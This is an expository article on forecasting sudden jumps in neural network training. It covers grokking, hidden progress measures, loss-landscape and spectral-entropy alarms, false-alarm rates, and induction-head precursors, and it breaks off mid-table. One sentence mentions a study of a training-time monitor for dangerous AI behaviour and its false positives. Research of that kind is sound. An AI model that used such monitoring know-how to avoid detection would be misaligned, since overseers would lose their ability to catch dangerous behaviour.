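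L = (s − w)²/2

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much the change would reduce the loss:

da/dt = b(s − w) and db/dt = a(s − w)

The product therefore changes at the rate

dw/dt = b(da/dt) + a(db/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − w)

If the two weights are equal, a² and b² both equal w, which gives

dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

When w is tiny, the factor w keeps growth slow even though the error is large. As w grows, it speeds up its own growth, until the shrinking error (s − w) slows it down again. The result is an S-shaped curve:

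w(t) = s / (1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

where w₀ is the starting value. With s = 1 and w₀ = 0.001, the curve runs as follows:

| Time | w | Natural logarithm of w | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −6.91 | 0.499 |
| 1 | 0.007 | −4.91 | 0.493 |
| 1.73 | 0.031 | −3.48 | 0.470 |
| 2.5 | 0.129 | −2.05 | 0.379 |
| 3.45 | 0.500 | −0.69 | 0.125 |
| 4.5 | 0.890 | −0.12 | 0.006 |

The effective weight reaches half its target at a time of about 3.45. By half that time, it has grown about 31-fold, but the loss has fallen by only 6%. Learning follows the same equation throughout, including at the moment of the switch.

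The switch looks more sudden when w starts closer to zero. If w starts at one millionth instead of one thousandth, it takes twice as long to reach half its target, but the climb from 10% to 90% of the target still takes about 2.2 units of time, so it fills a smaller part of the run. With a single weight in place of the product, the equation would be dw/dt = s − w, and progress would be fastest at the beginning. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) likewise shows that deep linear networks can learn in stages, while shallow ones do not.

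The assumption of equal weights matters because gradient descent keeps a² − b² constant in this model. If one weight starts at 1 and the other near zero, w starts growing at once and there is hardly any plateau. Saxe and colleagues consider equal weights a reasonable approximation when both start small and random. They found that the S-shaped curve roughly matched the learning of a nonlinear network on the same task, but warned that the match probably depends on the problem.

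The logarithm of w could be used to forecast the switch well, because it rises in a nearly straight line while w is small. A line drawn through its values at times 0 and 1.73 reaches the halfway mark at 3.13, which is about 9% too early because growth slows as w approaches its target. The forecast could be made at time 1.73, with half the waiting time still to go.

But the forecaster would have to know to watch w, and roughly what value it is approaching. This is easy in a model with one product of two weights. A large network has far more combinations of weights that someone could track, which is why researchers studying grokking have worked so hard to find the right progress measures.

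In principle, the loss contains the same information, because someone who knew the formula and the target could calculate w = s − √(2L) from a perfectly measured loss. In practice, the measured loss varies from one batch of examples to the next. Near the start, an error of 0.001 in the loss produces an error of about 0.001 in w, which is as large as w itself. By time 1.73 the loss has fallen by 0.029, but random variation of 0.05 either way would still hide the fall unless someone averaged many measurements.

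### Signs before the switch

Before colour became useful, random noise had given some of Löwe and colleagues' networks fairly large colour weights. These weights had no visible effect because the colour gates were almost closed. For example, a weight of 1.2 behind a gate of 0.01 contributes as much as a weight of 0.012 behind a fully open gate. They call this "silent knowledge", which is slightly overstated because colour was still random at that point, so the weights couldn't reflect any knowledge about it.

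On the first trial where colour was useful, the colour weight averaged 1.2 in the networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others, while the gates did not differ. If the weights in each group roughly followed a bell curve, this difference would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 for predicting which networks would switch. The difference was already present an average of 175 trials before the switch.

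Once colour predicts the answer, the learning rule makes each error push the colour gate open with a force proportional to the colour weight, while the penalty pushes the gate shut. The colour input was typically 0.22 and the penalty 0.07, so when the output misses its target by 1, the gate opens only if the weight is above 0.07/0.22, or about 0.32. Smaller errors require a larger weight. The average network that failed to switch was close to this limit, so random noise could easily decide the outcome. The delay therefore has a different cause here than in the two-weight model, where both numbers start small and there is no penalty.

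Löwe and colleagues also tested the effect of the weights directly by setting the weights of 99 new networks to the averages found in the networks that had switched. The share of networks that made a sudden switch rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. An alarm based on this level of colour weight would have sounded for all 99 networks and been wrong for 29. An observer would also have needed to know about the shortcut before it existed to choose colour as the thing to watch.

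Some evidence suggests that people's brains also change before their behaviour does. Schuck, Gaschler and colleagues (2015), in *Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Internally Driven Strategy Shifts*, scanned 36 people during an earlier version of the task. The position of a coloured patch determined the correct key, and its colour later became a shortcut. Eleven people started using colour, mostly abruptly. In these people, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, began to reflect the patch's colour about five minutes before they switched.

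A simple classifier based on this activity could partly separate future switchers from the others. It was most accurate about two and a half minutes before the switch, at 73%. If that is the share of people it classified correctly, it is only slightly better than predicting that nobody would switch, which would have been right for 25 of the 36 people, or 69%. Schuck and colleagues also aligned the recordings to the time of each person's switch, which is impossible in a live forecast, but they report that an analysis without this alignment could also distinguish the groups.

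People's own awareness gave no comparable warning. When asked afterwards, they said they had noticed the colour rule within about 12 trials of the switch, on average. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers stopped nine people soon after they began to use colour, and three said they had noticed the rule only because they had already started using it involuntarily. These reports rely on memory, but they suggest that people noticed the rule, at best, as the switch was happening, which is too late to forecast it. Warmth ratings would not have helped much in this task, because people did not know there was anything to find.

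Research on rats suggests the same. *Representational changes of latent strategies in rat medial prefrontal cortex* (Powell and Redish, 2016) found that when rats chose their own strategies, activity in the medial prefrontal cortex changed before their behaviour did. When the experimenters changed the rule for earning rewards, the activity changed after the rats had learned of the new rule but before they acted on it.

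### Do people switch in the same way as the networks?

Löwe and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour. They write that their argument "does not concern the subjective experiences related to insights", and add that present-day machines cannot have Aha moments because they lack awareness of their own thinking. An earlier version with a bolder title, *Regularised neural networks mimic human insight* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2023), stated that people tend to discover the colour rule through insight. The published abstract says that only some people discover it, and the new title refers to strategy switches, though the abstract still describes the human switch as reflecting an Aha moment. The questionnaire asked people whether and when they had noticed a rule, but not whether the discovery had felt sudden.

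The networks show that sudden, delayed and selective improvement doesn't require a special mechanism for insight. This matters because psychologists have often treated an abrupt change in behaviour as a sign of such a mechanism. But people may still have one, since very different processes can produce the same pattern of improvement.

People may instead learn about colour gradually and then decide to use it. Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues favour this explanation in *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change* (2019). In their two experiments, people who switched were aware of the link between colour and position. Those who had learned the link from frequent combinations also applied it to rare ones, as expected if they had made a general decision to use colour. If people had been recalling past trials, they should have switched first on the combinations they had practised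 most.

The 2015 scanning study further supports this account, because 16% of its participants noticed the colour rule but did not use it. For them, knowing the shortcut and adopting it were clearly separate steps. A closed gate in front of a large weight in a network looks somewhat similar, except that these people could describe the rule they were not using.

The question can't be settled with Löwe and colleagues' networks, because a single input represents both colours, so whatever a network learns about orange automatically applies to purple, with or without a decision. Other models of insight reproduce sudden changes by keeping several strategies available and switching between them, or by changing how they represent the problem. A fair test would need cases where these models and the gated network predict different behaviour.

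The task is also unusual as a test of insight. Schuck and colleagues say their results do not directly address insight, because the task has no classic problem to solve. People already had a method that worked and were not looking for another, whereas someone stuck on the water-lily puzzle knows an answer is missing. Löwe and colleagues regard the task as a special case of insight. Even if gradual learning fully explained the strategy switch in this task, insight in the lily puzzle could work differently, particularly since people usually solve that puzzle once, without hundreds of trials of feedback.

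In a follow-up study, *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of 'aha' moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of regularisation in people. They gave participants a 20-minute nap break shortly after colour became useful. The analysis included 68 people. Of the 28 who reached N2 sleep, a deeper stage than dozing, 24 later discovered the shortcut, compared with 10 of the 18 who stayed awake. The researchers had predicted a benefit from the lighter N1 stage instead, but did not find one.

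In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to discover the shortcut if their brain's electrical activity during the break fell off more steeply at higher frequencies. Löwe and colleagues suggest an indirect link to regularisation, since sleep may weaken connections throughout the brain, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the penalty in their networks corresponds to brain signals. A simple version of this idea also fits poorly with the 2024 networks, in which a stronger penalty made sudden switches rarer and later.

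## Grokking, or generalisation long after memorisation

The networks that learned the colour shortcut had four adjustable numbers and switched after a few hundred trials. Networks with hundreds of thousands of weights can take far longer. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported in *Grokking* that a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) could memorise its training examples early and learn the general rule only after about a thousand times as many training steps. They called this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

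The examples were equations in arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, like hours on a clock. In one task, the network had to divide one number by another. For example, 1 ÷ 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which wraps round to 1. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 49 comes after 48. The researchers trained it on half of the possible equations and tested it on the other half.

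Within 1,000 steps, the network got nearly all its training equations right. It barely generalised to the held-out equations until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. Training accuracy was almost perfect throughout this delay, so it didn't help predict the jump. The loss on held-out equations was misleading, because it rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before it began to fall.

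Perfect training accuracy doesn't show that a jump will come. Power and colleagues also trained networks to compute x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and these memorised their training equations but did not generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of all the equations. The division network would have looked like a failure at step 100,000 too, so these networks might also have generalised with more training.

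The amount of training data better predicted the delay before generalisation. On a task that involved combining reorderings of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the equations took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. An engineer with results from earlier runs could use this relationship to predict the delay without looking inside the network.

Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic, though researchers may have to induce it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, changing the size of the starting weights is enough to induce or eliminate grokking.

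### How a network adds with waves

The best-understood case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training, and the network generalised after about 10,000 steps. They then worked out the method it had learned.

The network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles:

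1. It represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines these with the standard identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. This gives the cosine and sine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 if c is right.
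4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the results, and favours the answer with the highest total.

Angles wrap round at 360 degrees, just as sums in modular addition wrap round at the modulus, here 113. With k = 1, each unit is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 30 is at 95.6. Their sum, 414.2 degrees, is the same direction as 54.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17, the correct answer since 130 − 113 = 17.

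A single frequency leaves some wrong answers almost tied with the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the one that is 8 too high scores only 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They therefore applied a Fourier transform, which separates a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the weights that represent the inputs. Only six frequencies were strongly present, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them.

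The weights that convert the last layer of neurons into scores for the 113 answers consisted almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The neurons' activity along the matching directions closely followed the sines and cosines of the angle for a + b, as the method requires. A simple formula with just one frequency described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

The most convincing evidence came from removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. When the researchers kept only the waves at those frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output had been slightly harmful.

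### Restricted and excluded loss

Researchers can apply the same removals to earlier checkpoints, which gives two internal progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when they keep only the five frequencies' waves for a + b, plus a constant, in the network's output. It falls as the wave method begins to work. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when they remove only those waves. It is low while memorisation is enough to fit the training data, and rises as the network comes to depend on the waves.

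These measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

A *circuit* is a part of the network that carries out a particular method. Here the wave circuit formed well before the test loss dropped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the timing to *weight decay*, a rule that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The wave circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so once it is complete, weight decay removes the memorised answers, and the test loss drops as they are removed.

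The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 steps before the test loss dropped, a lead time equal to 85% of the wait. But computing it means removing five frequencies that the researchers identified from the finished network, so at step 5,000 nobody would have known which ones to remove.

Two other measures don't need the list of frequencies, but neither would make a good alarm. One tracks how unevenly the network's weights are spread across all frequencies. It rose sharply only during cleanup, so it would have signalled the jump only as it happened. The other, the sum of the squared weights, fell smoothly while the circuit was forming, but weight decay lowers this sum anyway, so a fall alone doesn't show that a circuit is forming.

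Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict "*when* the phase transition will happen ex ante". Their measures still matter for forecasting because they show that a network can make steady internal progress for thousands of steps while its test score stays flat.

### Hidden progress on parities

The idea of hidden progress came from a simpler task. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak and colleagues gave networks strings of numbers, each either 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of the numbers at a few fixed positions, which the network had to discover. If three of 50 positions matter, there are 19,600 possible sets.

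A partial solution to the task does not lower the error. A network that has found two of the three positions and multiplies the numbers there still does no better than chance. For most of the networks tested, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

In a million trials, none of the networks succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if training were the lucky random search it resembles from the outside. The time to success also depended heavily on the starting weights and rather little on which examples the network saw. Much of the timing was therefore settled before training began, though nobody could predict it from the starting weights.

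Barak and colleagues attribute the plateau to a small difference in the training signal. Even at the start, the weights for relevant positions receive slightly different adjustments from the other weights, and training gradually amplifies this difference. They proved that on large problems, a simplified network's error stays at 49% or more for nearly all of the time before it succeeds. That network multiplies several learned quantities together, so its growth starts slowly for much the same reason as in the two-weight model.

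One of Barak and colleagues' progress measures is the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It increased steadily during the plateau and behaved differently in networks trained on random answers, where there was no rule to find. Unlike excluded loss, it can be computed without knowing the solution. But they chose it because their theory of how networks learn parities had already suggested it would work, and they did not develop it into a way to warn of a coming jump.

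### Oscillations in the early loss

Later researchers looked for signals usable during a training run. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) returned to the training loss after noticing that it tended to oscillate early in networks that later generalised.

They trained small transformers with many combinations of weight decay and *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. For each combination, they took the training loss over the first 400 steps, filtered out its slow trend, and measured the strength of the remaining oscillations. They compared that strength with the network's accuracy on held-out equations at step 10,000.

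On addition modulo 97, a map of oscillation strength across settings resembled a map of final accuracy. Oscillations could therefore warn of generalisation long before it happens. In one run, the network memorised its training data in under 300 steps and generalised after about 7,000, so a warning at step 400 would have come about 6,600 steps early.

The maps include settings where the network had not generalised by step 10,000, which counts in the method's favour. But the evidence is a visual resemblance, without an alarm threshold or a false-alarm rate. Notsawo and colleagues also found that high learning rates can strengthen oscillations without leading to grokking, which would be an obvious source of false alarms.

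The maps also compare different settings, so they do not show whether oscillations can distinguish two runs with the same settings. A record of which settings had worked before might therefore predict the outcome equally well. The signal concerns whether a network will generalise and does not predict when. Both tasks were small and algebraic, and the researchers leave language and images to future work.

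### The commutator defect

Suppose a network takes one training step on a batch of examples A and then another on batch B. If it had taken them in the opposite order, it would usually have ended up with slightly different weights. The *commutator defect* measures this difference:

D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖)

Here θ_AB is the network's weights after A and then B, θ_BA is its weights after the reverse order, and η is the step size. The gradients g_A and g_B give the direction and size of each batch's adjustment, and the double bars denote length. The defect is zero if the order makes no difference. It is large when the loss curves strongly around the current weights, so that the first step changes the second.

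Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured the defect every 100 to 500 steps, each time taking the median of five pairs of batches. Xu counted it as a warning when the median exceeded both 20 and ten times its early baseline. Xu had previously studied modular arithmetic. This time the networks learned either to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions (the SCAN task) or to track how deeply parentheses are nested.

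At the slowest learning rates, the alarm came more than 95% of the wait before generalisation, but each of these figures comes from a single run. At faster rates, the lead time varied a lot:

| Task | Learning rate | Alarm at step | Generalisation at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN | 0.00001 (slowest) | 3,000 | 115,000 |
| SCAN | 0.001 (fastest) | 800 | 1,700 |
| Parentheses | 0.00003 (slowest) | 3,000 | 68,000 |
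| Parentheses | 0.0001, three runs | 1,000; 9,000; 13,500 | 44,000; 32,000; 29,000 |
| Parentheses | 0.001, three runs | 200; 200; 200 | 2,900; 4,400; 7,500 |

The alarm came early, but it poorly predicted when the jump would come. In the last row, all three alarms came at step 200, although one network took more than twice as long to generalise as another. In the row above, the network with the earliest alarm was the last to generalise.

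Xu found that lead time grows slightly faster than the wait, following a power law with an exponent of 1.18 on SCAN. Xu takes this to mean that the alarm is most useful in slow runs. But an alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would produce nearly the same law, with an exponent of about 1.21 on the same 11 SCAN runs. Subtracting 1,000 steps removes more than half of a wait of 1,700 steps but less than 1% of a wait of 115,000, so lead time grows proportionally faster than the wait.

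The defect might still predict whether a network will generalise at all, but testing this requires networks that don't. One run on each task never generalised, but Xu leaves both out of the tables of individual runs. Xu also trained six control networks without weight decay, none of which generalised, and reports no false positives among them. However, Xu counted the controls that generalised, and a false-alarm rate would instead count those that triggered the alarm. In the earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold in networks that did not generalise, which is enough to pass the tenfold threshold, although the defect might still have stayed below 20. The alarm also missed one SCAN network that did generalise.

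The evidence that the signal transfers between tasks is stronger. Xu used the same threshold for arithmetic, SCAN and parentheses, with three different transformer designs. Another signal, based on how much of the change in the weights lies along a single direction, did not transfer. It began to fall before the network generalised on parentheses, but kept rising while the network generalised on SCAN. All the networks were small, though, with at most 1.5 million weights, and the tasks were artificial.

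Xu also intervened in training to test whether the defect is connected to the cause of grokking. Suppressing the kind of weight changes associated with the defect delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. Amplifying the defect roughly halved the delay before generalisation on the parentheses task but had no effect on arithmetic. A signal can be causally connected to the jump and still predict its timing poorly.

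### Spectral entropy

The most explicit attempt to predict the date comes from Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. They examined the hidden state just before a network's output. As the input changes, this state varies in many directions, and *spectral entropy* measures how evenly the variation is spread among them:

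H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log d

Here d is the number of directions and pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. Entropy is 1 if all directions share the variation equally and 0 if a single direction has all of it. In a layer with 128 directions, an entropy of 0.61 corresponds to an equal spread over about 19 of them.

Ten transformers learning addition modulo 97 started with an entropy of about 0.78 and generalised after 14,360 steps on average. Their entropy averaged 0.609 when they generalised, and Truong and colleagues treat this as a critical threshold. They state that every network crossed it before generalising. But entropy at generalisation ranged from 0.584 to 0.654, so at least one network generalised while still above the threshold.

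They predict the remaining time from the gap between the current entropy and the threshold:

remaining steps ≈ 245,000 × (H − 0.609)^1.65

For example, an entropy of 0.70 gives a forecast of about 4,700 steps. The gap explained 54% of the variance in remaining time, compared with 7% for the total size of the weights. A measure based on training accuracy did worse than always predicting the average.

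That comparison leaves out the simplest alternative predictor, the number of steps already taken, but entropy would probably have predicted better. Truong and colleagues list the generalisation times of five further runs, and a straight line based on elapsed steps would explain only about 12% of the variance in those times. Entropy therefore appears to contain some information about timing that the step count does not.

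The reported average warning of 12,370 steps is less useful than it sounds. It is measured from the first moment when the predicted date came within 20% of the true one, and nobody can recognise that moment until the network has generalised. The 95% prediction interval also extends about 6,000 steps either side of the forecast, so a forecast of 12,370 steps remaining would have a range of roughly 6,400 to 18,400.

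Truong and colleagues also report an average error of 3–4%, but they measured it one step before generalisation, when predicting that it would happen immediately would have been almost exactly right. A separate alarm, triggered by a rapid fall in entropy, came an average of 1,020 steps ahead, or 7% of the wait for generalisation.

The study includes one clear false alarm. A simpler network, without the transformer's attention mechanism, memorised its training data and its entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, but its test accuracy was still near zero after 80,000 steps. An experiment that disrupted the hidden states of 30 transformers provides some evidence in the other direction. Two failed to generalise within 50,000 steps, and neither crossed the threshold.

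The wave method helps explain the false alarm. In the transformers, entropy fell as the hidden states concentrated on waves useful for modular addition, whereas in the simpler network they concentrated on something else. Checking for the useful waves could have ruled out the false alarm, but that check requires already knowing how networks solve the task.

The threshold also differs between tasks. It was 0.655 for reorderings of five objects, so an alarm set at 0.609 would generally have come too late. The alarm for a rapid fall sounded before generalisation in only five of the ten runs on that task. Truong and colleagues suggest finding the threshold for each new task in a pilot run, but that run would have to generalise before it could provide one.

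### False alarms and similar curves

An alarm sensitive enough to catch every jump can raise so many false alarms that it is almost useless. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested another internal signal on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. A loose threshold caught all five, with a lead time of 1,774 steps, but raised false alarms in eleven of the other twelve. A strict threshold reduced the false alarms to three but caught only two of the five runs that grokked. The paper therefore recommends requiring the signal to stay high for some time. Howe also compared grokking forecasts by how much warning they gave at a false-alarm rate of 5% or less.

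One reason for false alarms is that networks with similar learning curves may be doing different things. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) shows this in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each example contains one weak feature that always gives the right answer and many random features unrelated to the answer. The model can quickly fit its training examples using chance patterns in the random features, but it learns the useful feature slowly.

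Its test accuracy depends on the ratio between the useful signal and the leftover noise:

test accuracy = Φ(θ / ‖w‖)

Here θ is the strength of the useful feature in the model's output, ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights on the random features, and Φ converts the ratio into a probability. If θ is 0.9 and ‖w‖ is 1, accuracy is 82%. If ‖w‖ then falls to 0.3 while θ stays the same, accuracy rises to 99.9%.

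A long wait can therefore have at least two causes. The model may still be learning the useful feature, or it may have already learned it and still be unlearning the random ones. The second cause is most likely when there are nearly as many random features as training examples. A progress measure that tracked only the useful feature would give very different lead times in the two cases.

A third possibility is that the model never reaches the target accuracy. Gning and Dohmatob found that when the signal is weak enough, too much weight decay prevents the model from learning the useful feature, but in other conditions the model groks with no weight decay. Power and colleagues also trained their division network without it, whereas Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. An alarm based on the effects of weight decay could therefore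 work in one setting and miss the jump in another.

Other sciences have had similar trouble with general-purpose warning signs. In ecology, the best-known candidate is *critical slowing down*, in which a system near a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations should become larger and last longer. Truong and colleagues compare their entropy forecast to critical slowing down.

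In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) looked for this signal in honey-bee colonies. Their mathematical models of colony collapse predicted it, and they found matching trends in real hive temperatures. But the trends were poor at distinguishing colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A plain fall in average temperature was a slightly better indicator.

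## Forecasting when induction heads form

A general-purpose warning sign has to work without knowing what the system is about to learn. Induction heads are an easier test because they depend on a component that researchers already know. An observer can watch for that component during training and measure how well it forecasts the jump.

### How a model continues a repeated sequence

An *attention head* is a component of a transformer that, at each token, draws information from selected earlier tokens. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After "a b c a b", it raises the probability of c, because c followed b the first time.

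Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, showed how forming induction heads changed a model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book. Once the heads had formed, the model was much better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it came up again, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

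An induction head can't do this alone. At the second b it has to find c, but nothing about the token c shows that it came after a b. A *previous-token head* in an earlier layer supplies that information:

1. At each position, the previous-token head looks one token back and copies that token's identity forward. The hidden state at c now records that b came before it.
2. At the second b, the induction head searches for a position that b came before. It finds c and raises the probability of c.

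Induction heads work on any tokens, so researchers detect them by showing the model a random sequence twice. A head's score is the average share of attention that a repeated token gives to the token that followed its first appearance. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) switched off the two previous-token heads in a language model with 127 million weights, and the score of one induction head fell from 0.70 to 0.01.

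Olsson's team found that induction heads form abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. In the same window, models became much better at using earlier text. The drop in their loss from the 50th to the 500th token of a passage grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. The change was visible as a small bump in the overall loss curve. Models with only one layer never showed this improvement, because an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

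Barez and colleagues point out that switching off a head in a trained model shows only that this model depends on it. A better test is to supply the information the model lacks and see whether the timing of the jump changes. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that attention heads could use the previous token directly. One-layer models then showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier.

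However, the previous-token head does not have to finish forming first. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified two-layer transformer with three necessary parts and proves that they always reach half strength in the reverse of the order in which the model uses them, so the previous-token part comes last. An untrained first layer spreads its attention over all earlier tokens, so its output includes a weak signal from the right one, and the later parts can start learning from that signal. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a previous-token head gives useful warning in a less simplified model.

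### Thirty runs with identical settings

Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language. Each token's probability depended on the token before it, and stretches of text repeated at varying distances, so the models could not learn to copy from a fixed position. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

Howe dated the jump by *copy advantage*, a measure of how much repetition helps the model predict the next token. The jump counted once this advantage reached 2 units of loss in two consecutive tests. At that level, repetition typically makes the correct token about 7.4 times more probable. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the preceding token.

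| Signal | Rank correlation with the time of the jump | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.977 | 975 steps |
| Best loss threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |
| Early gains in copying | −0.03 | Not reported |

The previous-token head gave 825 to 1,125 steps of warning, or about 15% of the time to the jump. The loss ranked the runs only as well as the head did, even though Howe chose the best threshold for it with hindsight. It also fell only as the jump was happening, and in at least one run its alarm came 25 steps late, so it was a nowcast rather than a forecast. The models became slightly better at copying before the jump, but these early gains were unrelated to when the jump came, so an engineer who tested only the models' behaviour could not have forecast its timing.

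The timing of the jumps varied little. They all came between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecast of step 6,525 for every run would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The precursor still allowed a much more precise forecast. Howe used 15 of the runs to set an interval from 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and the jump fell within that interval in all 15 remaining runs.

### Runs in which the ability cannot form

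To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 more models that could not form induction heads. Ten were trained on the same language without repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and five had only one layer. None of them set off the alarm.

That result surprised Howe, who had expected previous-token heads to form in the models trained without repetition. They did not, because in this language only the current token helps predict the next one, unless the text is repeating. The blocked runs were therefore an easier test than intended.

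Howe then designed a language in which the next token also depended partly on the one before the current token, so a previous-token head was useful even without repetition. In ten blocked runs on this language, the alarm went off every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. Relying on a precursor is risky, since a component needed for one ability may form because it helps with another.

The repaired alarm required two signals in the same test, the previous-token head and some early gain in copying. It never went off in the blocked runs of either language. In ten runs on the new language where induction heads could form, it predicted the order of the jumps exactly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

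This success is slightly puzzling because early gains in copying had no relation to timing in the first experiment. The combined alarm goes off when the later of its two signals appears. If previous-token heads formed as early in these ten runs as in the blocked ones, the copying signal must have set most of the alarm times. So early behaviour may help predict timing in one language but not in another. Ordinary text resembles the second language, since the next word usually depends on more than the current one.

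Across all of Howe's language experiments, the appropriate alarm never went off falsely in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls this false-alarm rate "certified", but 33 runs are too few to show that it is very low. If the true rate were 5%, the limit Howe set, there would still be an 18% chance of seeing no false alarms.

Howe's statement that earlier work on warning signs never scored them as forecasts is also slightly too strong. A month earlier, Nghiem and colleagues had reported lead times and false positives for their monitor of dangerous behaviour. All five of their false positives came from runs that later turned dangerous, so they would not be false alarms under Howe's definition, which counts whole runs. But their study had no equivalent of Howe's deliberately blocked runs.

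### Blind tests and the final rule

To test whether the forecasts would hold for other models, Howe fixed the rule and recorded it in a public code repository before training new models. The rule predicted a jump between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm.

The first blind test used wider models and less repetition, and the interval contained the jump in 10 of 10 runs. The second used a new table of token probabilities from the same kind of generator, which the paper calls an entirely different language, and the interval contained the jump in 9 of 10 runs. The rule raised no false alarms in the three blocked runs of each test. These are good results for a rule fixed beforehand, although the pass mark of seven out of ten was low. A rule that was right only 70% of the time would have passed about two times in three.

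Howe then looked for changes that would break the rule and found two. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, and halving the number of sequences per batch made it 2.35 times as long. A typical gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, far outside the predicted interval. The fixed rule had passed its blind tests because none of the changes in them happened to slow training.

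The gap turned out to be a fairly constant fraction of the whole wait. In 80 runs across all these experiments, the alarm typically came 84.3% of the way to the jump, with a range from 74% to 90%. This gave the final rule:

step of the jump ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. Suppose the alarm goes off at step 5,100. The forecast for the jump is then

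5,100 × 1.19 ≈ 6,070,

and the interval runs from 5,100 × 1.11 = 5,661 to 5,100 × 1.36 = 6,936.

In a third blind test, at a learning rate Howe had not used before, the jump fell within the forecast interval in all 5 runs. This is weak evidence, because the interval covers nearly every ratio found in the previous 80 runs. The central estimate is better evidence, because the five jumps came at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a forecast of 1.19 was off by at most about 3%.

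The wider interval makes the rule more robust but less useful. In the example, the interval is 1,275 steps wide, compared with 300 under the fixed rule, and almost three quarters as wide as the range in which all 30 original jumps occurred. An engineer who had already trained several models with the same settings would learn little from it and would do better to measure the usual gap for those settings.

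The rule also counts steps from the beginning of training, so it assumes that a model starts from random weights. Fittschen and colleagues instead trained a model on sequences of nested brackets, then reset its vocabulary and trained it on English. The model already had a previous-token head when its English training began, so the rule would imply an almost immediate jump. But the model formed induction heads no earlier than one that started from random weights.

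Nobody knows why the alarm comes about five sixths of the way through the wait for induction heads to form. Howe hypothesizes that the different things a model could learn compete to shape its weights, which would stretch the whole process in proportion.

### Evidence from public models

Howe's models were tiny, but some developers publish checkpoints of larger language models. Howe examined five series from the Pythia family and one from each of two generations of OLMo, all with at most about a billion weights. In each family, at least one checkpoint had a previous-token head but not yet the ability to copy:

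| Family | Tokens seen | Previous-token score | Copy advantage | Next checkpoint examined, with the ability present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
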